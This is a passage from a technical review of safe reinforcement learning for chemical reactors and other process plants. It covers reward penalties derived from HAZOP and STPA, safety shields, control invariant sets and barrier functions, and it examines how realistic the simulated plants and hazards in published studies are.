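$$L(s) = -V(s), \qquad L(s,a) = -Q(s,a)$$

During training, $L$ is constrained to be positive and not to increase over time. The study applied this method to four algorithms (PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG) and compared them with their ordinary versions and a nonlinear MPC controller. The abstract reports higher cumulative reward, less overshoot and less variability with all four. The constraint on the rate of change also smoothed jumps in the learned value functions, most visibly for PPO, DDPG and TD3.

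Less overshoot is useful on an unstable reactor, where a rise of a few kelvins can start a runaway. But stability does not guarantee safety, because a reactor can return to its set-point after a swing that opened the relief valve. To turn the result into a safety argument, an engineer would have to show that the reactor stays in a region where $L$ is below some value, and use the hazard analysis to show that this region contains no hazardous state.

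$L$ is also only an estimate, and the discounted future cost can rise from one step to the next even under the best possible policy. In the "too long" row of the coolant table, for example, the reactor passes through 350 K with too little of substance A left. If the reward depends only on temperature, the error at that moment is zero but larger errors follow, so the discounted future cost rises. The constraint is therefore better understood as a way to guide training than as a proof.

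### From unsafe control action to reward

None of these studies starts from a HAZOP or STPA table. *STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) has the most direct method for turning an unsafe control action (UCA) into a penalty, although it uses the method to analyse a system, not to run one. The method is meant to automate the last step of STPA by letting an RL agent encounter hazards and recording how it reached them.

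Analysts complete the first three steps of STPA by hand and then translate the results:

| In STPA | In RL |
|---|---|
| Variables of the controller's process model | State |
| Control actions | Actions |
| Control algorithm | Policy |
| Safe control action in a given context | Positive reward |
| UCA | Negative reward, and the episode may end |
| Hazard | State that the UCA leads to |

The test case is a set of platform screen doors, which separate passengers from the track in a railway station. The state consists of the door position (four values), the train's motion (stopped, ready to depart or moving) and whether the sensor detects an obstacle. With two commands, open and close, there are 48 combinations of state and action, half of them hazardous. Chang, Kwon and Kwon trained the agent for 1,000 episodes with the A2C algorithm, giving it a reward of 1 for each safe action, and then ran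 it for another 1,000 episodes. They report four hazards, 11 unsafe control actions and 38 loss scenarios.

Most of the hazardous combinations involve closing the doors on a person or object, but the most frequent hazard in the simulation was failing to close the doors before departure, at 38% of the total. Chang, Kwon and Kwon suggest that engineers use such frequencies to decide which hazards to address first.

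That seems risky, because the frequencies reflect the agent's mistakes, not those of a real door controller. With the doors fully open, the train ready to leave and nothing in the way, the agent chose "open" about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Longer training would have produced different frequencies for the same doors. Chang, Kwon and Kwon attribute the agent's modest average reward partly to the deliberately random selection of hazard states.

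The reward also conflicts with the first safety constraint, which requires the doors to be closed while the train is moving. The agent is rewarded for opening them whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the train is moving, so in four of the 24 states it is rewarded for breaking the constraint. This happens because a priority rule ranks closing on an obstacle above the other hazards. Both commands are dangerous in those states, so the real remedy is to stop the train, which the door controller cannot do. A UCA table can show such a conflict, but a reward has to favor one command, and anyone copying the method could easily miss that choice in the code.

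The coolant table for the example reactor has a similar conflict. At 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, setting the coolant to 302 K starts a runaway and setting it to 298 K loses production, and both settings are UCAs. If each carried a one-point penalty, the penalties would not favor lost production over a runaway. The weights should increase with the severity of the hazard, and a risk ranking like the one by Danko and colleagues could provide at least their order.

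Some rows translate well. For the feed deviation, the constraint from the simulated HAZOP gives a penalty of

$$\beta\,\max\!\big(0,\; T_f + 2.09\,T_c - 984\big)$$

With the feed at 360 K and the coolant at 300 K, the penalty is about $3\beta$, and the policy receives it immediately when it holds the coolant at 300 K. A penalty on reactor temperature would arrive minutes later, after many more actions, and the algorithm would have to work out which action caused it. Penalising the UCA itself should therefore make training easier, though no study found for this report has compared the two penalties on a reactor. The formula covers only slow changes on the cool branch, so the developer would still want a temperature penalty as a backup.

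The timing rows are harder to turn into penalties because a reward calculated from only the current state and action can't reflect how long the policy has held the coolant at 290 K. The developer would have to add the recent coolant settings to the state. Chang, Kwon and Kwon did not face this problem because they identified no duration-type UCAs for the doors. After adding the penalties, the developer could use the retraining loop in RL-STPA to test whether they eliminate the unsafe actions or only make them less frequent.

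### Penalising the start of a runaway

A temperature limit also gives little indication of whether a runaway has begun. Kummer's slides point to runaway criteria, which are mathematical tests for self-accelerating heating, as a way to detect one. They cite a 2026 article by Fricz and colleagues on RL agents that are "aware" of reactor runaway.

A simple criterion for the example reactor compares how fast heating and cooling grow when the temperature rises by one kelvin:

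| State | Extra heating from the reaction | Extra cooling from coolant and feed |
|---|---|---|
| Cool branch, 324 K | 2.1 K/min | 3.1 K/min |
| Unstable point, 350 K | 7.5 K/min | 3.1 K/min |

A penalty on the difference would be zero on the cool branch and positive at 350 K, before the reactor had warmed at all. It would also penalise a policy for holding the reactor steady at 340 K, as in one of the PC-Gym tests, because that state is unstable too. This is a fault if the team's hazard analysis allows the plant to run on the unstable branch, since the penalty would then discourage normal operation, but otherwise it is the desired effect.

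Another option, in the spirit of *Integration of resilience engineering and reinforcement learning in chemical process safety*, is to score recovery. The searches found no HAZOP behind that study. Rewarding recovery is reasonable because some disturbances will push a reactor off its set-point under any policy, but it can't replace a limit. Suppose one policy lets the reactor reach 356 K after a cooling fault and takes ten minutes to bring it back, while another lets it reach 375 K and takes four. A score based mainly on recovery time would favour the second policy, even though it exceeded the 360 K limit.

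## Turning safety constraints into shields and action filters

A reward penalty acts only during training. Once the policy runs the plant, nothing stops it from choosing a coolant setting that the penalty failed to discourage. A shield sits between the policy and the plant and replaces any action that a model predicts is unsafe.

### What a shield does at each step

Each control step has four parts:

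1. The policy reads the measurements and proposes an action, such as coolant at 302 K.
2. A process model predicts the state the plant would reach with that action.
3. The shield checks whether the predicted state belongs to a set of safe states.
4. If it does, the action goes to the plant. Otherwise the shield sends a replacement.

In symbols, with $f$ as the model, $R$ as the safe set and $b(x)$ as the replacement action,

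$$u_t = \begin{cases} \pi(x_t) & \text{if } f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) \in R \\ b(x_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the plant starts in $R$ and every state in $R$ has at least one available action that keeps the next state in $R$. If the shield can always find such an action, each step ends in $R$, so the plant never leaves it.

A proof that a shield is safe applies to the plant only as far as the model and the measurements are accurate. If the feed is 10 K hotter than in the model, or the coolant valve sticks, the shield can approve an action that takes the plant out of $R$.

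### Why a temperature limit comes too late

The simplest safe set is "every state below 360 K". The example reactor shows why that doesn't work. The figures here come from the two balances and the textbook constants, not from a published study. At 360 K the rate constant is about 2.0 per minute. With 0.5 mol/L of substance A and coolant at 295 K, the energy balance gives

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = (350-360) + 209.2 \times 2.0 \times 0.5 + 2.09\,(295-360) \approx -10 + 209 - 136 = 63\ \text{K/min}$$

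Colder coolant helps only a little. With coolant at 290 K, the reactor still heats at about 53 K per minute, falling to about 43 K per minute at 285 K. Stopping the temperature rise would take coolant at about 265 K (−8 °C), which is below the freezing point of plain water.

A reactor that runs away from 350 K would have used up some of its A on the way, so it would reach 360 K with about 0.45 mol/L instead of 0.5. That isn't enough to save it. Suppose the policy sets the coolant to 302 K at the unstable point and leaves it there, and a shield switches to 290 K once the reactor reaches a chosen temperature. Even if the coolant changes instantly, the results are:

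| Shield switches to 290 K coolant at | What the reactor does next |
|---|---|
| 355 K | Stops heating almost at once |
| 356 K | Peaks at about 357 K |
| 357 K | Passes 360 K, then 370 K, and is still accelerating |
| 360 K | Passes 400 K about 20 seconds later |

The point of no return for a 360 K limit is between 356 and 357 K on this path. The reactor takes about 26 seconds to warm from 350 to 355 K, but only about 4 more seconds to reach 357 K. A shield that compared the temperature with a 355 K threshold every 25 seconds would measure 354.4 K at its first check and do nothing. The reactor would pass 360 K about ten seconds later.

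A shield with a prediction step could act at that first check, because its model predicts how the reactor will behave over the next 25 seconds, starting from 302 K. It would have to cool hard, though, which has its own hazard. A reactor that has used up extra A can drop into the cool state after the temperature returns to normal, as the "too long" row of the coolant table showed. The safe set therefore also needs a lower boundary and must account for concentration.

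### Computing the safe set from the dynamics

Control engineers call a set that meets the guarantee's condition a control invariant set. Song Bo and three colleagues use one in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, on the same reactor with the same constants. They require the reactor temperature to stay between 345 and 355 K and let the coolant temperature vary from 285 to 315 K. A graph-based algorithm then finds the largest control invariant set within those limits.

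The set excludes some states that satisfy the limits, as two examples at 354 K show, with rates again calculated from the constants. With 0.5 mol/L of A, coolant at 285 K cools the reactor by about 10 K per minute. With 0.6 mol/L, the reactor heats at about 18 K per minute despite the same coolant, and passes 355 K within four seconds. Both states satisfy the temperature limit, but in the second the controller can no longer prevent a violation.

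Bo and colleagues use the set twice. In training, every episode starts inside it, and an action that would take the plant outside it gets a reward of −1,000 instead of the usual +10,000. The simulator then returns the plant to its previous state so that the policy can try again. They trained 20 policies with PPO and tested each without a shield on 10,000 episodes of 200 steps, counting an episode as a failure if the plant left the set.

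| Training episodes | Failures with the set used in training | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.42% | 34.30% |
| 50,000 | 4.84% | 14.58% |

Failure rates varied widely around the average, although all 20 policies used the same method and trained for 10,000 episodes. The best policy failed in 0.02% of test episodes and the worst in 13.90%, so an engineer who trained only one policy could get either result.

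In operation, a "Safety Supervisor" carries out the four steps above. When it rejects an action, it retrains the policy on the predicted failure and gets another action from it. After a set number of rejected attempts, it takes a known safe action from a backup table. Bo and colleagues chose a policy that failed in 7.91% of episodes without the supervisor. With the supervisor, the plant stayed in the set in all 10,000 episodes. The retrained policy failed in 0.02% of episodes when tested alone.

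The proof behind this result allows the policy unlimited attempts to find a safe action, but in a plant the attempts must fit within the control interval. That interval is 6 seconds, and one retraining update takes about 2 seconds when the supervisor also allows for disturbances, so Bo and colleagues consider two updates per step feasible. In practice the guarantee depends on the backup table, which somebody has to fill with actions that work. Retraining during operation also complicates the hazard analysis, because the results of testing the policy for unsafe control actions before start-up no longer describe the policy running a month later.

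The study also shows how the guarantee depends on the model. Bo and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K and computed a smaller set that is invariant under all of them. At each step, the supervisor searches for the worst disturbance within those bounds and rejects the action if that disturbance could push the plant out of the set. The plant stayed in the smaller set in all 10,000 episodes. When the supervisor instead used a prediction that ignored disturbances, 28 episodes failed.

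A HAZOP could supply those bounds. The 10 K rise in feed temperature that made the example reactor run away from its cool state is five times the 2 K this shield allows for, and the 375 K feed in the PC-Gym test is an even larger deviation. Before training a policy, a team could set the bounds at the largest deviations it considers credible and recompute the set. If the new set is empty, no controller limited to this coolant range can keep the plant within its limits through every such disturbance.

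Safety and profit conflict here too. The most profitable steady state that Bo and colleagues found within the set is at 354.98 K, 0.02 K below the limit. Policies trained with an economic reward settled far from this state, which Bo and colleagues attribute to the balance between profit and safety in the reward.

### Barrier functions

Computing an invariant set explicitly is practical for two state variables and hard for many. A control barrier function avoids listing the safe states. It is a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter permits only actions for which

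$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The closer the plant is to the safety limit, the more slowly it may approach it. For the example reactor with $h = 360 - T$, the condition becomes $dT/dt \le \alpha\,(360 - T)$, which sets an upper limit on the coolant temperature at every moment. The filter then applies the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

The choice of $\alpha$ determines whether this works. Suppose the reactor starts at the unstable point, the policy always outputs a coolant temperature of 302 K, and the coolant can go no lower than 290 K. With $\alpha$ at 1 per minute, the filter starts to lower the coolant temperature when the reactor reaches about 351 K, and never needs it below about 295 K. With $\alpha$ at 10 per minute, the filter does not act until about 356.5 K and soon needs coolant below 290 K, so the condition becomes impossible to satisfy and the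 reactor passes 360 K. A barrier function guarantees safety only if the equipment can always deliver the action it requires, and checking this takes the same knowledge of the dynamics as computing an invariant set.

A control Lyapunov-barrier function adds a second requirement, that the plant moves towards its set-point. This would address the weakness of the stability constraints by Neto, Capron and colleagues, which allow a dangerous swing as long as the reactor then returns to its set-point. The two requirements can conflict, for instance when the reactor is below its set-point temperature but has so much unreacted A that it needs cooling. The designer has to give the barrier requirement priority in such cases.

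Bo and colleagues note that most work combining RL with invariant sets, including sets defined by barrier functions, comes from robotics. They expect the approach to be harder to apply to chemical plants because the processes are large, strongly nonlinear and tightly interconnected.

### Filters that learn their model from data

Many plants have no model good enough for either method. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, learn both the policy and the filter from recorded operating data. Their plant is a simulated 1 m³ CSTR running an exothermic polymerisation loosely based on that of vinyl acetate in benzene. Every 30 minutes the policy adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. The tasks are a start-up and two grade changes, one up and one down.

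The data come from simulated PI controllers with random tunings, run 100 times for 100 hours on each task. Cautious tunings failed to reach the set-point in that time, while aggressive ones could cause a runaway in the start-up and the downward grade change. Durkin and colleagues trained one policy to imitate these controllers and another with implicit Q-learning, an RL method that learns from recorded actions without trying new ones.

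The filter is a second neural network that predicts a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its structure makes the cost convex in the action, so for each state the cost surface is a bowl with no false valleys. At every step the filter moves the proposed action downhill:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, \nabla_a \hat c(s,a)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the move. A variant uses the curvature of the bowl to choose it.

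Durkin and colleagues call this a safety layer, but it adjusts every action without testing whether the action is safe. With a small enough $\eta$, the adjustment lowers the predicted cost, but the true cost falls only if the prediction is right. The convex network's bowl shape makes the correction predictable but the cost predictions less accurate. In a test on the upward grade change, which starts at a cost of 15, the convex network's mean prediction error was 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network.

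The definition of the cost is the larger problem. It adds the error in polymer concentration, in kg/m³, to the error in temperature, in kelvins:

$$c = |e_{C_P}| + |e_T|$$

With a set-point of 350 K and 100 kg/m³ of polymer, a reactor at 350 K with 85 kg/m³ has a cost of 15. A reactor at 360 K with 100 kg/m³ has a cost of 10 and so counts as better, although it is only about 5 K below the roughly 365 K at which Durkin and colleagues place thermal runaway. At the beginning of a start-up the cost is 100, all of it from missing polymer, so it strongly favours adding initiator and does little to restrain the filter. The safety index of Marques and Alvarez had a similar fault, since a fall in viscosity could hide a rise in temperature.

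The policy and the filter also receive no measurement of the initiator concentration. The runaway temperature depends on this as well as on the monomer concentration, which is measured, so two reactors with the same readings could be at different distances from a runaway.

Durkin and colleagues report that offline RL, particularly with the correction, can outperform traditional control and stay stable in all three tasks. This is good evidence that the correction improves set-point tracking. Their remark that the cost could include violations of pressure, flow or temperature limits is more useful for safety. A one-sided temperature term with a large weight would remove the trade-off described above, and a hazard analysis could supply the limit and the reason for it.

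### A shield derived from STPA

One shield found in the searches takes its constraints from a hazard analysis, but it was built for a cruise ship's heating, ventilation and air conditioning, not a chemical process. Shahinas (2025) describes it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning based Optimization of a Cruise Ship Energy Management System*, a master's thesis at Aalto University on the ship's hotel section. The detailed simulation covers four cabins and a hallway. The policy sets air temperature, humidity and flow, and charges or discharges a battery. The constraints come from an STPA of a general cruise-ship air-conditioning system. The thesis gives the example that cabins must not exceed 25 °C.

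The thesis reports 87% fewer safety violations, which is easy to misread as the effect of the shield. The comparison is with fixed settings that ignore all measurements, and three changes contribute to it. These are the averages per simulated day on a surrogate model, a neural network that imitates the detailed simulation:

| Control | Violations | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 388.5 | 7.0 MWh |
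| RL with a separate safety cost | 167.0 | 6.7 MWh |
| RL with shield | 64.4 | 6.4 MWh |
| RL with reward written by a language model | 72.1 | 10.9 MWh |
| RL with both | 48.9 | 11.5 MWh |

Replacing the fixed settings with an unshielded RL policy achieved about two thirds of the reduction. The safest version used 64% more energy than the fixed settings, although the project aimed to save energy. Shahinas prefers the version with the shield and a handwritten reward, which did well on both safety and energy use.

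The remaining violations are surprising because the shield predicted the result of each action with the same surrogate that served as the plant in the test, so its predictions were exact. The violations probably occur because the shield replaces a rejected action by drawing another from the same policy. This doesn't help if the policy rarely proposes a safe action in that state, or if no safe action is left. An invariant set with a backup table prevents both situations.

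Shahinas also tested the shield on the detailed simulation, where the prediction and the plant differ. Violations fell by 14%, from 77 in one simulated day without the shield to 66 in one day with it. On the surrogate, the shield had cut violations by 32% for policies with the same type of reward. One day is too short to establish the size of the gap, but a weaker effect is to be expected when the model is inexact.

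Another limitation is that the surrogate calculates cabin conditions from the weather, the time and the current settings, with little information about earlier conditions. This may be acceptable for cabin air, but it would matter far more on a reactor, because a runaway depends on the state the reactor is already in. With coolant at 300 K, the example reactor has three steady states, and a model that ignored the reactor's history could not identify which one the reactor was near.

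The thesis and a companion paper seem to contradict Bo and colleagues on using shields during training. In *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Shields Derived With System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, King, Shahinas and Atmojo (2025) found that blocking unsafe actions during training made it harder to learn a safe policy. Shahinas suggests this is because the policy never receives the negative reward for those actions. Bo and colleagues found that intervening during training helped on the reactor. The results probably differ because Bo and colleagues let the policy receive the penalty for the predicted failure before they reset the state.

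### Restricting what the policy decides

An engineer can give the policy fewer decisions to make instead of checking every action. Brandner and Lucia (2025) do this for a simulated industrial semi-batch polymerisation reactor in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. Such plants usually follow a recipe, for example "increase the feed at this rate until the total mass reaches that value", and conventional loops hold the temperature in between. The policy chooses 14 numbers over three phases, including feed rates, temperature set-points and controller gains, but does not change the recipe's structure.

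Brandner and Lucia compared these policies with a fixed recipe, with an MPC controller that knew the exact model, and with ordinary RL that sets the flows and temperatures directly. They trained 288 direct policies with different settings. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the time limit, and only two of those violated constraints in less than 5% of the observed states. The better of the two averaged 6.32 violations per batch, or 1.54% of states. The three recipe policies had no violations in 50 batches and finished more than an hour faster than the fixed recipe, though MPC was the fastest.

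The large difference from direct RL is unlikely to come from tuning alone, since both kinds of policy went through the same search over settings. Still, fifty batches without a violation are compatible with violations in up to about 6% of batches. No component checks the recipe policy's choices during operation. Brandner and Lucia train it with penalties and argue that a recipe designed by experts should be safe within a range of values that experts have certified, but they do not describe how to certify that range.

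A HAZOP team could readily set a maximum for each of the 14 numbers, because it can discuss them one at a time. Applying "more" to the feed ramp, the team would ask what happens if monomer enters faster than it reacts. Applying "later" to the end of a phase, it would ask how much can build up. The policy could then choose freely below these maximums, provided the team had also considered combinations of the numbers.

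This design reacts more slowly because the policy chooses its values only at the start of a phase, and the conventional control loops then run until the phase ends. If the cooling fails halfway through, the policy cannot respond until the next phase, so an independent trip has to stop the feed.

One constraint in this model addresses that failure by limiting the adiabatic temperature, the temperature the contents would reach if cooling stopped and the remaining monomer reacted. For the example reactor at 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, the corresponding temperature is about 455 K. Unlike an ordinary temperature limit, this limit restricts how much unreacted material the controller may accumulate while the reactor temperature is still normal.

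### A learned correction beside a conventional controller

A residual policy keeps the conventional controller and adds a learned correction to its output:

$$u_t = u_{\text{PID}}(x_t) + \pi(x_t)$$

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, test this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements. They replace the controller of the valve that admits feed A and simulate a loss of that feed, which is a "less flow" deviation in HAZOP terms. They trained the policy on a 65% loss and then also exposed it to a 70% loss. These sizes are well chosen, since they were picked to lie at the limits beyond which the plant shuts down.

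The score is the negative set-point error added up over an episode, so values nearer zero are better:

| Controller | 65% loss (trained) | 70% loss (new) |
|---|---|---|
| PID alone | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learned policy alone | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| Both together | −1.85 | −6.25 |

At 70% the learned policy could not restore normal flow alone, and the PID controller supplied the missing correction. Keeping the PID controller therefore has an advantage over replacing it outright. However, the scores exclude the start of each run, when the two controllers were still adjusting to each other. An operator would care about that phase because it comes right after the new controller is switched on.

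The equation does not make the PID controller the safety net it is described as, because nothing limits the size of $\pi(x_t)$ and a large wrong correction can overwhelm the conventional output. In a harder version of the task, where the policy received all 41 measurements, a residual policy without further aids scored −21,845 on average, much worse than PID alone at −14,942. The best version scored −14,274. It used a statistical model to recognise abnormal conditions and activated the learned policy only then.

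Abbas and colleagues use the PID controller for normal operation, which it handles well, and switch to the learned policy during the disturbance, which the PID controller handles poorly. A shield's usual, more cautious arrangement is the reverse, with the learned policy running the plant in familiar conditions and a proven controller taking over when something looks wrong. Their choice makes sense for performance, but it puts the policy in charge in the conditions for which training data are scarcest.

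Limiting the correction, for example to 5% of the valve's travel, would let a HAZOP team assess the design. The team would ask what happens if the valve is 5% further open or closed than the PID controller's setting, regardless of the network's output. The PID controller would still need testing, since the PI loop that Danko and colleagues studied caused oscillations without a learned policy.

### Where the constraints came from

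| Study | Plant | What restricts the action | Source of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Simulated CSTR | Model prediction and invariant set | Temperature and concentration limits, stated without a hazard analysis |
| Durkin and colleagues | Simulated polymerisation CSTR | Correction along a learned cost | Authors' choice: distance from set-point |
| Brandner and Lucia | Simulated semi-batch polymerisation | Fixed recipe structure; penalties in training | Process limits in an existing industrial model |
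| Abbas and colleagues | Tennessee Eastman process | PID output added to the policy's | No explicit constraint; disturbance sized near the shutdown limits |
| Shahinas | Cruise-ship air conditioning | Surrogate prediction and a new draw from the policy | STPA |

The strongest guarantee and the best-founded constraints come from different studies. Bo and colleagues prove that the reactor stays in its set, but their study doesn't explain why 355 K is the right limit. Shahinas can trace the constraints to an STPA, but dozens of violations a day still occur with the shield. Combining the two approaches on a reactor looks feasible with existing tools. A team would take the limits and disturbance sizes from a simulation-based HAZOP, use them to compute the invariant set, and check proposed actions against that set. The searches found no study that does this.

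The hazard analysis should also cover the shield, because the shield is a controller with its own unsafe control actions. It can fail to block a dangerous coolant setting, block one that the reactor needs, or send its replacement too late. A thermometer shared by the shield and the policy is the obvious common cause of failure. If it reads 3 K low, a reactor at 357 K appears to be at 354 K, and the shield treats a state past the point of no return as recoverable. The policy makes the same mistake. The high-temperature trip therefore needs its own sensor and a setting low enough to stop the reaction in time.

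## How realistic the simulated plants and hazards were

Penalties and shields both depend on the simulated plant and on the hazards it includes, and the realism of the plant and of the hazards needs to be judged separately. Cutting off all cooling to a simulated reactor described by two equations would probably be a better safety test than giving a detailed plant model nothing harder than a small change of set-point.

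### The plants in PC-Gym

Bloor and colleagues describe four plants in their benchmark suite. The last column follows from the equations they print.

| Plant | What the model calculates | What the controller sets | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTR | Concentration and temperature | Coolant temperature | Pressure, liquid level, side reactions, the cooling-water system |
| Five-stage extraction column | Solute in the liquid and the gas at each stage | Liquid and gas flow | Temperature, pressure, flooding |
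| Potassium sulfate crystalliser | Dissolved solute and four measures of the crystal sizes | Temperature | Cooling equipment, blocked pipes |
| Four water tanks | Four levels | Two pump voltages | Tank height, so no tank can overflow |

Of the simulated plants, only the CSTR can have a runaway reaction. Real extraction columns can flood, but no controller action can flood the simulated one because its liquid and gas volumes are fixed at 5 m³ per stage, whatever the flow rates.

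How hard a plant is for RL to control also has little to do with how dangerous it is. On a normalised scale, the three algorithms fell short of the ideal controller by 0.008 to 0.016 on the CSTR and by 0.579 to 0.950 on the water tanks. Rankings on these tasks reflect how well the algorithms track set-points.

The CSTR model makes control easier than it would be in a real plant. Measurement noise in the published example is only 0.1%. In the feed-temperature tests, the policy also receives the feed temperature as an input, so the SAC policy that overreacted to a 375 K feed had a direct reading of the change. A plant would need a working thermometer in the feed line to supply this input, and its HAZOP would need a row for the thermometer's failure.

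The missing cooling system probably matters most. With the textbook constants, switching to 290 K coolant when the runaway reached 355 K stopped the temperature rise almost at once, but only because the calculation let the coolant temperature change instantly. If the coolant instead covers about 63% of the change in the first 5 seconds and then approaches 290 K ever more slowly, the reactor passes 360 K about 17 seconds after the switch, and its temperature is still rising at an increasing rate. Production reactors with a water jacket usually respond more slowly than that.

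Bloor and colleagues also test a temperature constraint, which requires the reactor to stay between 321 and 327 K. With the textbook constants, the cool steady state persists until the reactor has warmed to about 336 K, so a policy that reaches 328 K violates the constraint without creating a danger. The test measures only whether a policy respects the limit, and showing that the limit marks a hazard requires separate evidence.

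A penalty reduced the reported probability of violation from 7.27% to 0.03%. The paper defines this as the share of episodes with a violation, but it shows 50 runs, and one bad run in 50 would be 2%. The figure probably counts control steps instead, since one bad step in 50 runs of 60 steps is 0.03%. For a hazard such as runaway, the share of episodes is the number that matters, and it could be much higher.

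### The Tennessee Eastman process

The Tennessee Eastman process is closer to a whole plant. Downs and Vogel published it in 1993 as a control problem modelled on a real process. It connects a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. A recycle stream carries unreacted gas back to the reactor, so an upset can travel round the plant and back to where it began. The standard list of 20 disturbances includes feed changes, a slow drift in the reaction rate and cooling-water valves that stick.

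The model also has shutdown limits, such as a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa and a reactor temperature of 175 °C, and the simulation ends when one is crossed. The benchmark can therefore show that a controller brought the plant to an emergency shutdown, but not whether the shutdown worked or what a relief valve released. The CSTR in PC-Gym cannot show even that a shutdown occurred.

Abbas and colleagues used a revised version of the model. Their learned controller took over only one of the 12 manipulated variables, and they tested it against only one disturbance, the loss of feed A.

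### A vinyl chloride column in Aspen

Engineers usually simulate distillation in commercial packages such as Aspen, which include data on how mixtures boil. *Intelligent Control on Industrial Vinyl Chloride Monomer Column* (Ansari and Taqvi, 2025) models a column that separates vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, from ethylene dichloride. The column is almost 27 m tall, has 40 trays and takes in about 65,600 kg of feed per hour.

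The study compared a PID controller with a neural network and with a neuro-fuzzy controller, which learns if-then rules with gradual boundaries. Each controller had to hold the composition steady at the top and bottom of a distillation column by adjusting the reflux, which is condensed liquid returned to the top, and the flow through the reboiler, which heats the bottom.

The Aspen column is far more detailed than anything in PC-Gym, but little of that detail reached the controllers. Ansari and Taqvi took 2,500 samples from the simulation, one per minute, and fitted simpler models that predict the two compositions from the two flows. These models omit pressure, drum level and cooling water, so they cannot represent a loss of cooling even if the Aspen column could. The paper does not make clear whether the final comparison used the Aspen column or the fitted models.

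The better of the fitted models matched the data by 95.9% for the top composition and 98.4% for the bottom. The data came from the simulation, although the abstract refers to real-time data, so these percentages measure how well one model imitates another. They are not evidence that either model matches the real column.

The disturbance test is milder still. Ten minutes into the run, Ansari and Taqvi shifted each composition by 0.006 mole fraction, a change they attribute to unknown external sources. The top product went from 99.0% to 99.6% vinyl chloride, and the vinyl chloride in the bottom product fell from 1.0% to 0.4%. Both products became purer than the plant required, so a HAZOP team would at most note some wasted steam. The neuro-fuzzy controller corrected the shift best, but this result is relevant only to product quality, not to the release of vinyl chloride, a flammable, carcinogenic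 gas. Ansari and Taqvi leave fault detection and robustness analysis to future work.

### Which hazards the studies included

The table compares these three controller studies with an industrial one. Mukharror, Harun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Operators’ Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns*, simulated two working columns at a refinery complex in Malaysia. The columns have conventional controllers, so the study is useful here only for comparing hazards.

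| | Bloor and colleagues, CSTR | Ansari and Taqvi, vinyl chloride column | Abbas and colleagues, Tennessee Eastman | Mukharror and colleagues, refinery columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of deviation | Feed at 330 to 370 K instead of 350 K; one test at 375 K | 0.006 mole fraction in each product | 65% or 70% loss of feed A | Total loss of cooling water or of reflux |
| Duration | 20 control steps | Prolonged; end not stated | In the first tests, from the first half of a 5-hour run into the second | To the end of the run |
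| Sensor and valve faults | Measurement noise only | Not stated | Not stated | Reflux valve fails closed |
| Loss of cooling or power | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Cooling lost; power not stated |
| Start-up and shutdown | Not stated | Not stated | Emergency shutdown at the plant's limits | Automatic stop of steam and reflux pump |
| Relief and interlocks | Not stated | Not stated | Shutdown limits; relief not stated | Relief valves, steam cut-off, pump trip |
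| Operator action | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Isolate the column within one or two minutes |
| Release or explosion | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Flow through relief valves and to the flare |
| Who chose the hazards | Authors | Authors | Authors | Follow-up to a plant's layer of protection analysis, with plant staff |

Some of the missing items would take little work to add. PC-Gym feeds disturbances into the model as extra inputs, so a user can already change the feed temperature during a run. A user can simulate a stuck coolant valve with one line of code that repeats the previous action. Senczyszyn and colleagues' list for the drone, which includes sensor noise, delays and actuator lag, could serve as a first draft. The researchers lacked a reason to include such faults, and a hazard analysis provides one.

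Other studies fill individual gaps. Durkin and colleagues include a start-up. Brandner and Lucia limit the adiabatic temperature in their reactor, which protects against lost cooling but does not itself simulate the loss. Bo and colleagues' shield allows for worst-case disturbances, but only up to 2 K. None of the learned-controller studies found for this report simulates a complete loss of cooling and follows it through to a relief valve.

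### When a column loses its cooling water

Mukharror and colleagues built their models from the plant's own drawings, data sheets and control descriptions. The purpose was to check two doubts raised by the layer of protection analysis: whether the relief valves were large enough and whether operators had time to act. The first column, C-1, holds about 1,100 m³ and has five relief valves. The second, C-2, receives the product of C-1 and has three. These are the times after each failure:

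| Column and failure | High-pressure alarm, steam stops | Relief valves open |
|---|---|---|
| C-1, cooling water lost | 7 min | 9 min |
| C-1, reflux lost | Never | Never |
| C-2, cooling water lost | 3 to 4 min | 5 min |
| C-2, reflux lost | 8 to 9 min | 9 to 10 min |

Shutting off the steam does not stop the pressure from rising, because two of the three reboilers on each column take their heat from an upstream column. In a model of one column with one heat source, the interlock would appear to work.

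Losing the reflux has very different consequences on two similar columns, so a worksheet row copied from one to the other would be wrong. In C-1, the pressure rises by only about 0.4 bar because the condenser is large enough to handle all the vapour. In C-2, the liquid that no longer returns to the column fills the reflux drum, and the pressure climbs steeply once the drum is full.

A composition controller could make a loss of cooling worse. On C-1 the reflux flow stays at its set value after the cooling stops, so the pump empties the drum and trips after about 14 minutes. A learned controller that responded to falling purity with more reflux would empty the drum sooner. Nobody tested the controllers in the vinyl chloride study without cooling, so it is unknown whether they would do this. On C-2, such a controller acting once a minute, the sampling interval in that study, would have time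 for one or two actions between the alarm and the relief valves opening.

The simulation also showed a fault in the pressure protection. The five relief valves on C-1 all open at the same pressure, all close when the pressure drops, and open again as heat keeps arriving. This cycling can damage the valves, and it appears only if the simulation continues past the first opening. Setting two of the five valves to open at 97% of the original opening pressure made the cycling much less frequent.

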